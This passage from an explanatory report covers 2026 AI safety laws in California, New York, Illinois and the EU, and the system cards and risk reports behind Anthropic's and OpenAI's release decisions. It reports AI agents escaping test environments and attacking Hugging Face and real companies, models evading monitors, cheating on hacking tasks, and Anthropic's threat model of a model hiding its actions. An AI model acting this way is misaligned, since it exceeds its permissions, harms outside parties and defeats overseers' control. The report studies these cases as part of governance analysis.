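Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could later compare the two versions, but ordinary readers have to trust the developer's description.

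SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The law protects employees who assess these risks and report violations or serious dangers to the authorities. Their reports could reveal whether a company softened its published findings. These reports are exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general must publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

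Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The penalty section covers only large developers, so smaller ones must publish a report but face no fine under it. For a company large enough to be fined, $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the company might worry more about the damage a public lawsuit would do to its reputation.

### The vetoed bill, New York and Illinois

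In 2024 California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. A developer that followed its own policy and reported everything honestly could still have broken the law if a court found the remaining risk unreasonable.

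Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it would apply stringent standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in high-risk settings, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 53 also covers models based on the scale of their training, but the objection matters less for a disclosure law because a developer whose harmless model is covered by mistake has to write a report rather than defend its right to release the model.

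After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was written to turn their June 2025 recommendations into law. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the new bill much narrower than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the bill was weakened further after lobbying by technology companies, losing provisions on safety and liability.

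New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited releases that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it in December after negotiating amendments that removed this ban. As the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains, the enacted law closely follows California's, with published safety frameworks, transparency reports and a system for reporting serious incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows higher fines for repeated violations, up to $3 million. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute, favors the similarity because it spares developers conflicting state rules.

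Illinois adopted the same approach in July 2026 and added a requirement that the other two states lack. Large developers there must have an independent auditor review their compliance every year, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The auditor could discover that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, which a reader of the published report might never notice. But a compliance audit doesn't evaluate the company's policy itself, so a company could pass even if its policy permits the release of a very dangerous model.

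Other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, have considered similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of advanced AI. That opposition could matter in California, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The European model report

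European rules come closest to requiring a written argument for release. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

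A month earlier, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet the AI Act's obligations. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that have not signed must still obey the Act and show the Commission by other means that they do.

Under the Code, a developer writes a model report before putting a model on the European market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer identified, its test results and its safeguards, and includes reports from outside evaluators where there are any. One measure covers the reasons for proceeding. The developer must provide:

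- a detailed justification of why the systemic risks from the model are acceptable, including the safety margins it used
- the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how it made the decision to proceed, including whether outsiders' views influenced it

If a developer argued that its filters keep dangerous biological knowledge from novices, the first item would require it to show that the remaining risk is below the level it accepts, allowing for errors in its tests. Under the second item, it might state that the argument fails if someone finds a reliable way around the filters or steals the model's weights. Stein-Perlman asked companies in 2025 to explain what would change their minds, and the second item makes that explanation a formal commitment.

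A signatory has also promised not to release a model unless it judges the risks acceptable. But it chooses its own criteria, so the regulator can examine its justification, but the Code does not set a maximum level of risk.

The developer must send the report to the AI Office, a part of the Commission, by the time it releases the model. It may redact only what national security law requires it to. If it is acting in good faith, it may deliver the complete version up to 15 business days late, but it must still send its reasons for proceeding by the time of release. The developer does not need the AI Office's approval to release the model.

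The public sees much less, because signatories publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The summary must describe the risk assessment and safeguards in general terms, but need not reproduce the justification. The public may therefore never see the reasons given to the AI Office, and the public reports required in California need not include the developer's reasons either. The confidential reports should be better evidence of how companies make release decisions than most published cards, because the Code requires signatories to explain the decision itself.

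For the first year, the Commission could not punish a company that ignored these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore act when it disagrees with a developer's argument for release, though it cannot recall open weights.

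### The allegations against OpenAI

In 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Both complaints concerned OpenAI's duty to follow its own policy, not a failure to publish a report.

The first accusation came in February and concerned the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that it was the first model OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

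OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that could also work on its own over long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on indirect ones. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had read the documents, did not find them ambiguous.

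A court would have to decide what OpenAI's words meant. SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith, but has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework. If OpenAI's reading was wrong, having acted in good faith might only lower the penalty. But if a company may explain an unclear rule in the report for the model the rule covers, the policy does little to restrain the release.

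The second accusation, in September, was simpler. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026), the framework commits the company to assess each new model for four dangers: cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For each danger, the company must assign the model a tier from one to three, which determines the safeguards it needs. The EU's Code singles out the same four dangers, so OpenAI probably wrote the framework with both laws in mind.

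The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it also used to justify releasing Astra. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. The gap stood out because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

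OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer governance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular regulations. However, the governance framework does more than summarise existing practice, which weakens this reply. It commits OpenAI to a specific step that the Preparedness Framework does not include.

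If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it appears not to have followed its framework. If it assigned them privately, it appears to have left required results out of its reports, because SB 53 makes developers summarise the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks. OpenAI's best defence may be that its cards covered the same risks under different names. This defence could work for cyberattacks and biological weapons but is weaker for loss of control. Manipulation is a separate case because it does not clearly fall under the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Outsiders could not check the models against the standard OpenAI had published, but this does not prove that releasing them was unsafe.

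The official response to these accusations has been limited. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the July escape, in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws on its title page, and its opening pages deal with experimental models, not the missing tiers.

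Still, the complaint makes similar charges. It alleges that OpenAI violated its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, and that the company told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the complaint also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are accurate, the attorney general struggled to learn what the company knew, even with legal powers that readers of a transparency report lack.

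### Undisclosed changes to safety frameworks

A developer's duty to follow its own policy is less useful if the policy can change without anyone noticing. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how often this happens, using every available version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the companies had published at least two versions. Across 12 pairs of consecutive versions, Zhu traced 710 commitments and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved or added each one.

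A change counted as material if it altered who had to act, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, how binding it was, what the company would disclose or what consequence would follow. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn of it. The eight pairs that came with such an account contained 392 material changes.

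| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only that something in that area had changed | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu calculates two rates of silent revision from these counts. The lenient rate includes only the changes that the company did not mention at all:

118 ÷ 392 = 30%

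The strict rate adds the partly announced ones:

(118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

The other four pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions.

In one case, Google DeepMind removed a numerical example from its framework's threshold for models that speed up AI research. The old version gave doubling the pace of 2020 to 2024 as an example of substantial acceleration, while the new one referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement described its thresholds as sharpened but did not mention the removal. Anthropic published marked-up copies of five of its seven revisions, but not of the largest. Its account of that revision clearly identified 28 of the 86 material changes.

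Companies weakened, removed or relocated 75% of the existing commitments that they materially changed. They also added 173 new commitments, and counting these, weakenings make up slightly under half of all material changes. Where companies described their revisions, they failed to clearly announce 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone hid changes on purpose, since people who write changelogs may simply be most interested in what they have added.

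A serious limitation of the study is that versions of Anthropic's Claude did much of the coding and no second person coded the changes independently. Zhu, who had designed the coding rules, also settled the disputed cases. The reviewing models often gave different answers on whether a change was announced or only partly announced, so the 64% is less certain than the 30%. The result also depends on the size of the unit counted. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

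SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version within 30 days, with a justification. The EU's Code requires signatories to send the AI Office each update with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A company can meet either requirement with a general explanation that omits many individual changes. The strict rate was 60% for revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for those completed afterwards, but three pairs before and five after are too few to judge the law's effect. Zhu recommends requiring a list of every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would provide most of this information with little effort, and would help anyone trying to establish which rules applied on the day a company released a model.

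### Arguments for and against disclosure laws

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is the fullest defence of SB 53. It argues that AI changes so quickly that a detailed rule may soon be wrong, but a government that waits for certainty may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and makes them disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

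This approach has real advantages. A legislator in 2025 could not have chosen a sensible pass mark for the tests of late 2026, and a fixed test might have become too easy within months. Disclosure also gives critics something definite to check. The Midas Project could identify the missing tiers because OpenAI had published a framework that promised them. (Several of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but are not all disinterested.)

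SB 53 is weaker on checking reports than on requiring them. It gives no state body the power to test a model or examine a full report before release. Singer and colleagues call the law a first step and accept that California must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, objects that companies choose the rules they have to follow. He told Nolan that SB 53 requires very little, since a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, keep to it and be honest about it. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the law with ten principles for governing AI and found only partial or vague agreement with those it examined. It also raises the question of whether a law centred on disclosure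 is an adequate response to catastrophic risk.

Letting companies choose their own rules can also discourage them from making strong commitments. A company that promises outside tests before every release may be fined if it misses one, while a company that made no such promise can't be fined for skipping them. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise companies to promise less or to write vaguely. Zhu's counts do not show that this has happened, because companies were already weakening their commitments before SB 53 took effect. But the incentive will remain as long as the law enforces promises without setting a minimum.

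Other critics complain of too much paperwork. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed two auditing bills that California enacted in September 2026. It argued that the bills would create a separate state regime while national and international standards were still being developed. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*, written on behalf of startups, argues that a template designed for the largest developers also affects small companies that build on their models. The direct burden on those companies should be small. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer itself has used or intends to use, so it does not cover a startup that makes small changes to someone else's model. The startup may still face new contract terms.

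There is better evidence of duplication inside the large companies. OpenAI has a governance framework for regulators in addition to its Preparedness Framework, which it calls its foundation. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Zhu found that Anthropic had moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document without mentioning this in its account of the revision. A second framework can still be useful, and OpenAI's governance framework includes a danger that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. But if a company makes its decisions under one document and writes the other for regulators, the law may produce a document that has no influence on releases. SB 53 avoids some repetition by accepting an existing system card as the transparency report.

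OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI also supported the two auditing bills. One sets criteria for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other bars unregistered people from conducting covered AI audits from 2029. Both define an audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor would not have to judge whether a release was wise.

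LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The resulting proposals appeared on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) states that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". The proposals would require independent testing during training, development and release, and would allow the state to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency.

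These recommendations are not law. If the legislature adopts them, California will have to decide how much risk is acceptable, which SB 53 left to developers. It will also have to find tests good enough to enforce that limit. A state standard based on unreliable tests could block harmless models and approve dangerous ones, but the tests would be no more reliable if developers set the standard.

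## What release reports said and which decisions they recorded in 2026

By 2026 the largest developers were spreading their case for a release over several documents. Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model. In February and August it also published risk reports, in which it argued how much danger all its models pose, including unreleased ones. OpenAI publishes system cards too, and before its riskiest launch of the year it posted two notices about the danger. The documents vary widely in length. Anthropic's August risk report has 186 pages and the system card that followed it about 210, while OpenAI summarized the safety of GPT-6 Astra for the public in seven points.

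### One model in two forms

On 1 September Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, which has filters that block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has the same weights but looser filters, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for both discusses each danger separately.

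| Danger | Anthropic's judgment | What the release relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Help with known chemical or biological weapons | The model may be able to give significant help to people with basic training; the risk is low but not negligible | Filters that work in real time, exemptions for approved users only, rewards for reporting ways around the filters, and protection of the weights against theft |
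| Help with new chemical or biological weapons | The model cannot replace the few leading specialists | The test results, plus limits on advanced biology research |
| Cyberattacks | The model is the strongest Anthropic has released | Deliberately broad filters in Fable 5.1, looser ones for vetted users |
| Research that speeds up dramatically | The model is below the threshold | The finding that Anthropic's own progress has not doubled in pace because of AI, and that the model is not close to replacing its researchers |
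| Catastrophe through the model's own misaligned actions | The risk is low, no longer very low | The argument in the August risk report |

For known weapons, Anthropic states which scores it considers notable. It had set a threshold of 0.80 on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. On a test of practical virology, the model scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221. Zach Stein-Perlman had complained in 2025 that companies published such scores without explaining what they meant. In this case, readers can see why Anthropic treats the model as dangerous and relies on filters.

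The judgment about new weapons is harder to assess. To cross that threshold, a model would have to stand in for rare human expertise. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet rated a model as equal to a world-leading specialist. But Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. The biologists were plant disease specialists on two teams and general microbiologists on three. The graders could not reliably distinguish the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who answered thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

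This comes close to the substitution the threshold describes. Anthropic replies that the specialists still noticed technical trade-offs the model had missed, and that the model rarely has new ideas and makes mistakes only an expert would catch. The exercise also concerned defending a crop. Anthropic may well be right that the model falls short of the threshold, but the margin looks small, and the company restricted advanced biology research in any case.

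Anthropic's handling of manipulation is less convincing. A version of the model without refusal training ran a simulated influence campaign and scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of danger. The company called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Both objections are sound, but they presumably also applied before the test, and the company would have welcomed a low score as evidence that the model was safe.

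To guard against cyberattacks, Anthropic chose filters that it knows will block some harmless work. It also loosened one rule, so that people at every level of access may search source code for vulnerabilities. The vetting does not cover every use of Mythos 5.1, because any company on Anthropic's enterprise plan can scan its own software with Claude Security, which runs on the model. The limits in the two-form release therefore vary in strictness, and readers have to work out which ones apply to whom for each danger.

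Anthropic's cards are long but incomplete. In June, Anthropic released the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a 319-page card. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic did not disclose the models' size, design or training methods. Two days after publishing the pair's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected errors in it, including charts labelled with the wrong model's name.

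### Anthropic's argument about misalignment

The last row of the table depends on Anthropic's risk reports, which contain a standing argument about all its models. Each system card explains what the new model changes in that argument.

The argument about misalignment concerns a model that meets three conditions: people rely on it heavily, it has wide access to sensitive systems, and it can pursue a goal by itself and hide what it is doing. Such a model might do something irreversible that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic accepts that the danger applies to Mythos 5.1 and to some earlier models, so it cannot simply argue that they are too weak. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February begins instead with two claims:

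1. Experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model all make a dangerous one unlikely in the first place.
2. Tests before release found no dangerous, coherent goals, only limited misbehaviour in particular contexts.

Anthropic also relies on its monitoring and security to catch what the tests miss. If all of this holds, the remaining risk is small even for a capable model.

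Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 quotes the company's commitment to write such a report for every future frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that compliance with its policy would not depend on difficult and subjective judgments of how capable a model is. Anthropic prepared the report before the launch but planned to publish it shortly afterwards, so its staff could have used the argument to decide on the release, but outsiders could object only once the model was out.

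Anthropic rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as very low but not negligible. It called the risk very low but higher than for previous models in its report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at the model's level of ability, but wrote that the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

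The two versions of the Mythos Preview report reach different conclusions. Both state that Anthropic must reduce risks faster. In one, the company believes it has an achievable path to keeping risks low. In the other, it makes the much narrower claim that it sees a path to significant improvement only for the alignment failures it has already identified.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low in August. It did so because its models had hacked real companies in three incidents during tests of their cyber abilities, without Anthropic's knowledge. On 10 August, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas member of the US House of Representatives, published a letter demanding details (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). A follow-up letter from the office gives a timeline based on Anthropic's reply. The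 earliest incident took place in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

The incidents weaken the argument because Anthropic's tests before release had not led it to expect such behaviour, and its checks did not catch the behaviour when it happened. A milder interpretation is that a model may have mistaken a real company for part of the exercise, which would be an error rather than defiance of its instructions. Anthropic told the members of Congress that it had run experiments on what the models believed. The company attacked would have suffered the same intrusion in either case. Anthropic describes the higher rating as a sign of its greater uncertainty, which seems the right conclusion from evidence that it already held but had not read.

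Eighteen days after publishing the new rating, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model somewhat better at acting covertly than its predecessors. Anthropic argues in the card that these abilities do not raise the risk above the level assessed in August.

### What the August report admitted

In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed a lapse in its filters against help with biological weapons, which it had relied on to justify releases since Claude Opus 4. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on conversations with the company's contractors. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, calls the result a quiet, retroactive downgrade of the rating for known weapons.

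Stein-Perlman had written in August 2025 that he was unsure whether the companies' filters were always on. Anthropic's were not always on for contractors. Contractors are a smaller group than the public, and more is known about them, so the actual danger was probably modest. The gap matters more as evidence about the documents. For eleven months, Anthropic's cards relied on a safeguard that was partly off, and nobody who wrote or read them could tell, because a test of how well a filter works does not show whether it is running.

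The February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, by the outside group METR, concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, although Anthropic had given METR additional material that was not public. METR was criticizing the argument, so the claim could still be true. METR later tested Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that the findings were consistent with its own assessment of low risk. But according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expressed less confidence about this risk in August because its best tests had become too easy for its models.

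Anthropic removes text from the public versions of these reports when it thinks the text would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. Readers need to know whether each redaction protects the public or the company. METR's access to unpublished material partly remedies this, since a reviewer who has seen more can at least report whether the argument holds.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi wrote that he had doubted such reports would be worth much, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a good deal of alarming information that it did not have to disclose. His judgment depended on the company not silently leaving out the worst, which no outside reader can check. Still, a report written only to reassure would probably not have mentioned eleven months without filters.

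### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards at that level even during development, and the company had never rated a model Critical before 2026.

A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, and OpenAI released the model two days later.

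OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a web browser component into attacks. OpenAI warned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and broke in through a different one it remembered. OpenAI then built a version of the test with 20 flaws made public after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

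In the most realistic tests, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code of a widely used product and ordinary research tools. They supervised it but offered no ideas. Astra had a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra took 12 more hours to break the official version. It also took full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

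An outside laboratory, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not break into any fully hardened target. One browser and one operating system are also fewer than the "many" systems in the definition. OpenAI could have used these facts to argue that Astra was only High, but it chose the stricter rating. Critics had accused it of doing the opposite with o3 in 2025.

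The case for releasing Astra runs roughly as follows:

1. Harm could come from attackers who use the model, or from the model acting without permission.
2. Attackers will mostly fail, because Astra refuses harmful requests, separate filters catch others, and accounts that look risky face stricter limits.
3. The model will mostly stay within its instructions, and automatic monitoring will stop it if it does not.
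4. Only a small group of testers will get its advanced cyber abilities at first, followed by approved defenders.
5. Together, these measures sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

The evidence for the second step is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to get around its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve of these requests still got past Astra's own refusals, so the argument also depends on the filters and access limits.

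For the third step, OpenAI drew on its models' attack on Hugging Face in July. It gave models very hard hacking tasks with a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra still received warnings for more serious misbehaviour, but about half as many as Sol.

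This step is weaker than the 56-to-nothing comparison suggests. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added to the card that the absence of failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and clarified how the test related to Astra's training. Earlier readers of the card therefore saw the result without the fullest statement of its limits. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) did disclose on launch day that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when told to, and was better at this than its predecessor.

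OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. That is reassuring about customers' use of those products, but it doesn't address the problem inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full danger.

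The last step is a judgment. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the launch-day overview explains how low the risk had to be, or what test result would have kept the model back. The company's leaders can also reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, so OpenAI both set the rule and decided that it had met it. (The Midas Project's complaint under SB 53 is that it used the wrong framework to do so.)

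Astra is one of the best-documented delays of a release. OpenAI wrote that it had held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested protections. It postponed the work after a test result triggered a published rule requiring those protections. That result is not the only explanation for the delay, since OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face incident. The system card came out too late to contribute to the delay. OpenAI had warned outsiders before the release in two earlier notices, but these contained much less evidence than the card.

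The card's biology section improves on 2025's by giving, for each of four tests of practical knowledge, a score above which OpenAI considers a model dangerous. These thresholds usually come from the results of human experts. Astra scored 55.78% on the virology test, above the threshold of 31%, and 41.36% on finding errors in published laboratory procedures, below the threshold of 54%. On the third test, where the threshold is 80%, Astra scored 63.33%, but many of its failures were refusals, and its score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted those as correct. On this stricter count, three of the four results were above their thresholds, so OpenAI treated Astra as High.

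The company set threshold scores on new tests for Critical biological ability with advice from 14 outside experts, a task it called difficult. It also retired an older test after finding that some versions of the model had worked out part of the answer from the name of a file setting. The thresholds are provisional, but critics can now dispute specific numbers.

OpenAI also became more consistent about when it publishes model cards. In 2025 it had declined to write one for GPT-4.1. In 2026 it published a card with the preview of GPT-5.6 and promised an update for the general release. It published that update on 9 July in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). For late 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists cards or addenda even for updates to smaller models.

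### Claude Mythos Preview and other restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and published a system card, but gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. It never released that version to the general public. The main reason Anthropic gave was the model's ability to find large numbers of severe software vulnerabilities automatically. SiliconANGLE describes it as the first language model able to do this.

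Anthropic linked its decision not to release its most capable model to what it had measured, but stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. It restricted the model because of the danger of cyberattacks, for which that policy, its main one, set no limit. The policy's thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, automated research and misalignment, and Anthropic's cards treat cyberattacks in a separate section. Misalignment was not the reason for the restriction, since the company rated that risk very low.

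A company deserves some credit for acting on a danger its rules don't cover, but those rules would also have allowed it to release the model. Other motives could have favoured a small launch, such as the cost of running a large model or the prestige of having one too dangerous to sell. Unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, Anthropic gave up sales of a finished product, so publicity alone is a less likely explanation. The model card recorded the decision, but it was published with the announcement, so its readers had no part in the decision.

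The restriction on models of this class lasted about two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters, and Mythos 5 to selected partners without some of those filters. Anthropic had changed the safeguards, and the models were, if anything, more capable than before. Staged release is supposed to work this way, and the later card at least shows what the company thought it needed before the next stage.

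According to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software vendor Bike4Mind, Anthropic suspended access to both models three days later, on 12 June, after a US government directive under export controls, and said it was working to restore access. A government can force a hosted model offline within a day, and the 319-page card on the models' safety did not prevent that in this case. The card stayed online throughout.

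In August, Anthropic disclosed another unreleased model, which it called Model 2. Anthropic considered the model a noticeable improvement on Mythos 5 for many internal tasks, and its staff were using it heavily, but the company had no plans to release it. Axios added that Anthropic was not slowing its AI development in general. A company may keep a model private because it is dangerous, expensive or soon to be out of date, so the decision alone is poor evidence of caution.

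### Models at work before any card appears

Model 2 shows the main weakness of reports that accompany a release. Developers use new models for their own coding and research well before customers see them, and some models never reach customers. A system card published on launch day describes this period of internal use only afterwards, if at all.

Several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened in that period. Models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's internal tests. The three Anthropic incidents also happened during tests, and SiliconANGLE reports that one involved an unreleased model. No warning in a system card could have helped the companies that were attacked, because the danger came from a use the public did not know about.

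Anthropic's risk reports partly fill the gap because they cover unreleased models, but they are slow. The report published on 14 August describes the company's models as of 15 July. If Anthropic gave its staff a new model on 16 July and published its next report six months after the August one, outsiders might not read about the model until mid-February, seven months later. The company can publish a separate report sooner, as it did for Mythos Preview.

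OpenAI's rules have a different gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal duties, applies its risk process to models released to outsiders, but to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight. The Preparedness Framework is stricter for a Critical model. Under it, OpenAI encrypted the files of Astra-based models, required the models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them, began with a period of restricted use, and paused any work that did not comply. The company says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public release. Details of these measures became public on 3 September, after the internal stage was over.

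California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. Officials who read them could learn of a dangerous model before its release, but SB 53 gives those officials no power to stop its use.

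### Proposals for earlier reports

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation well before release, as a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents.

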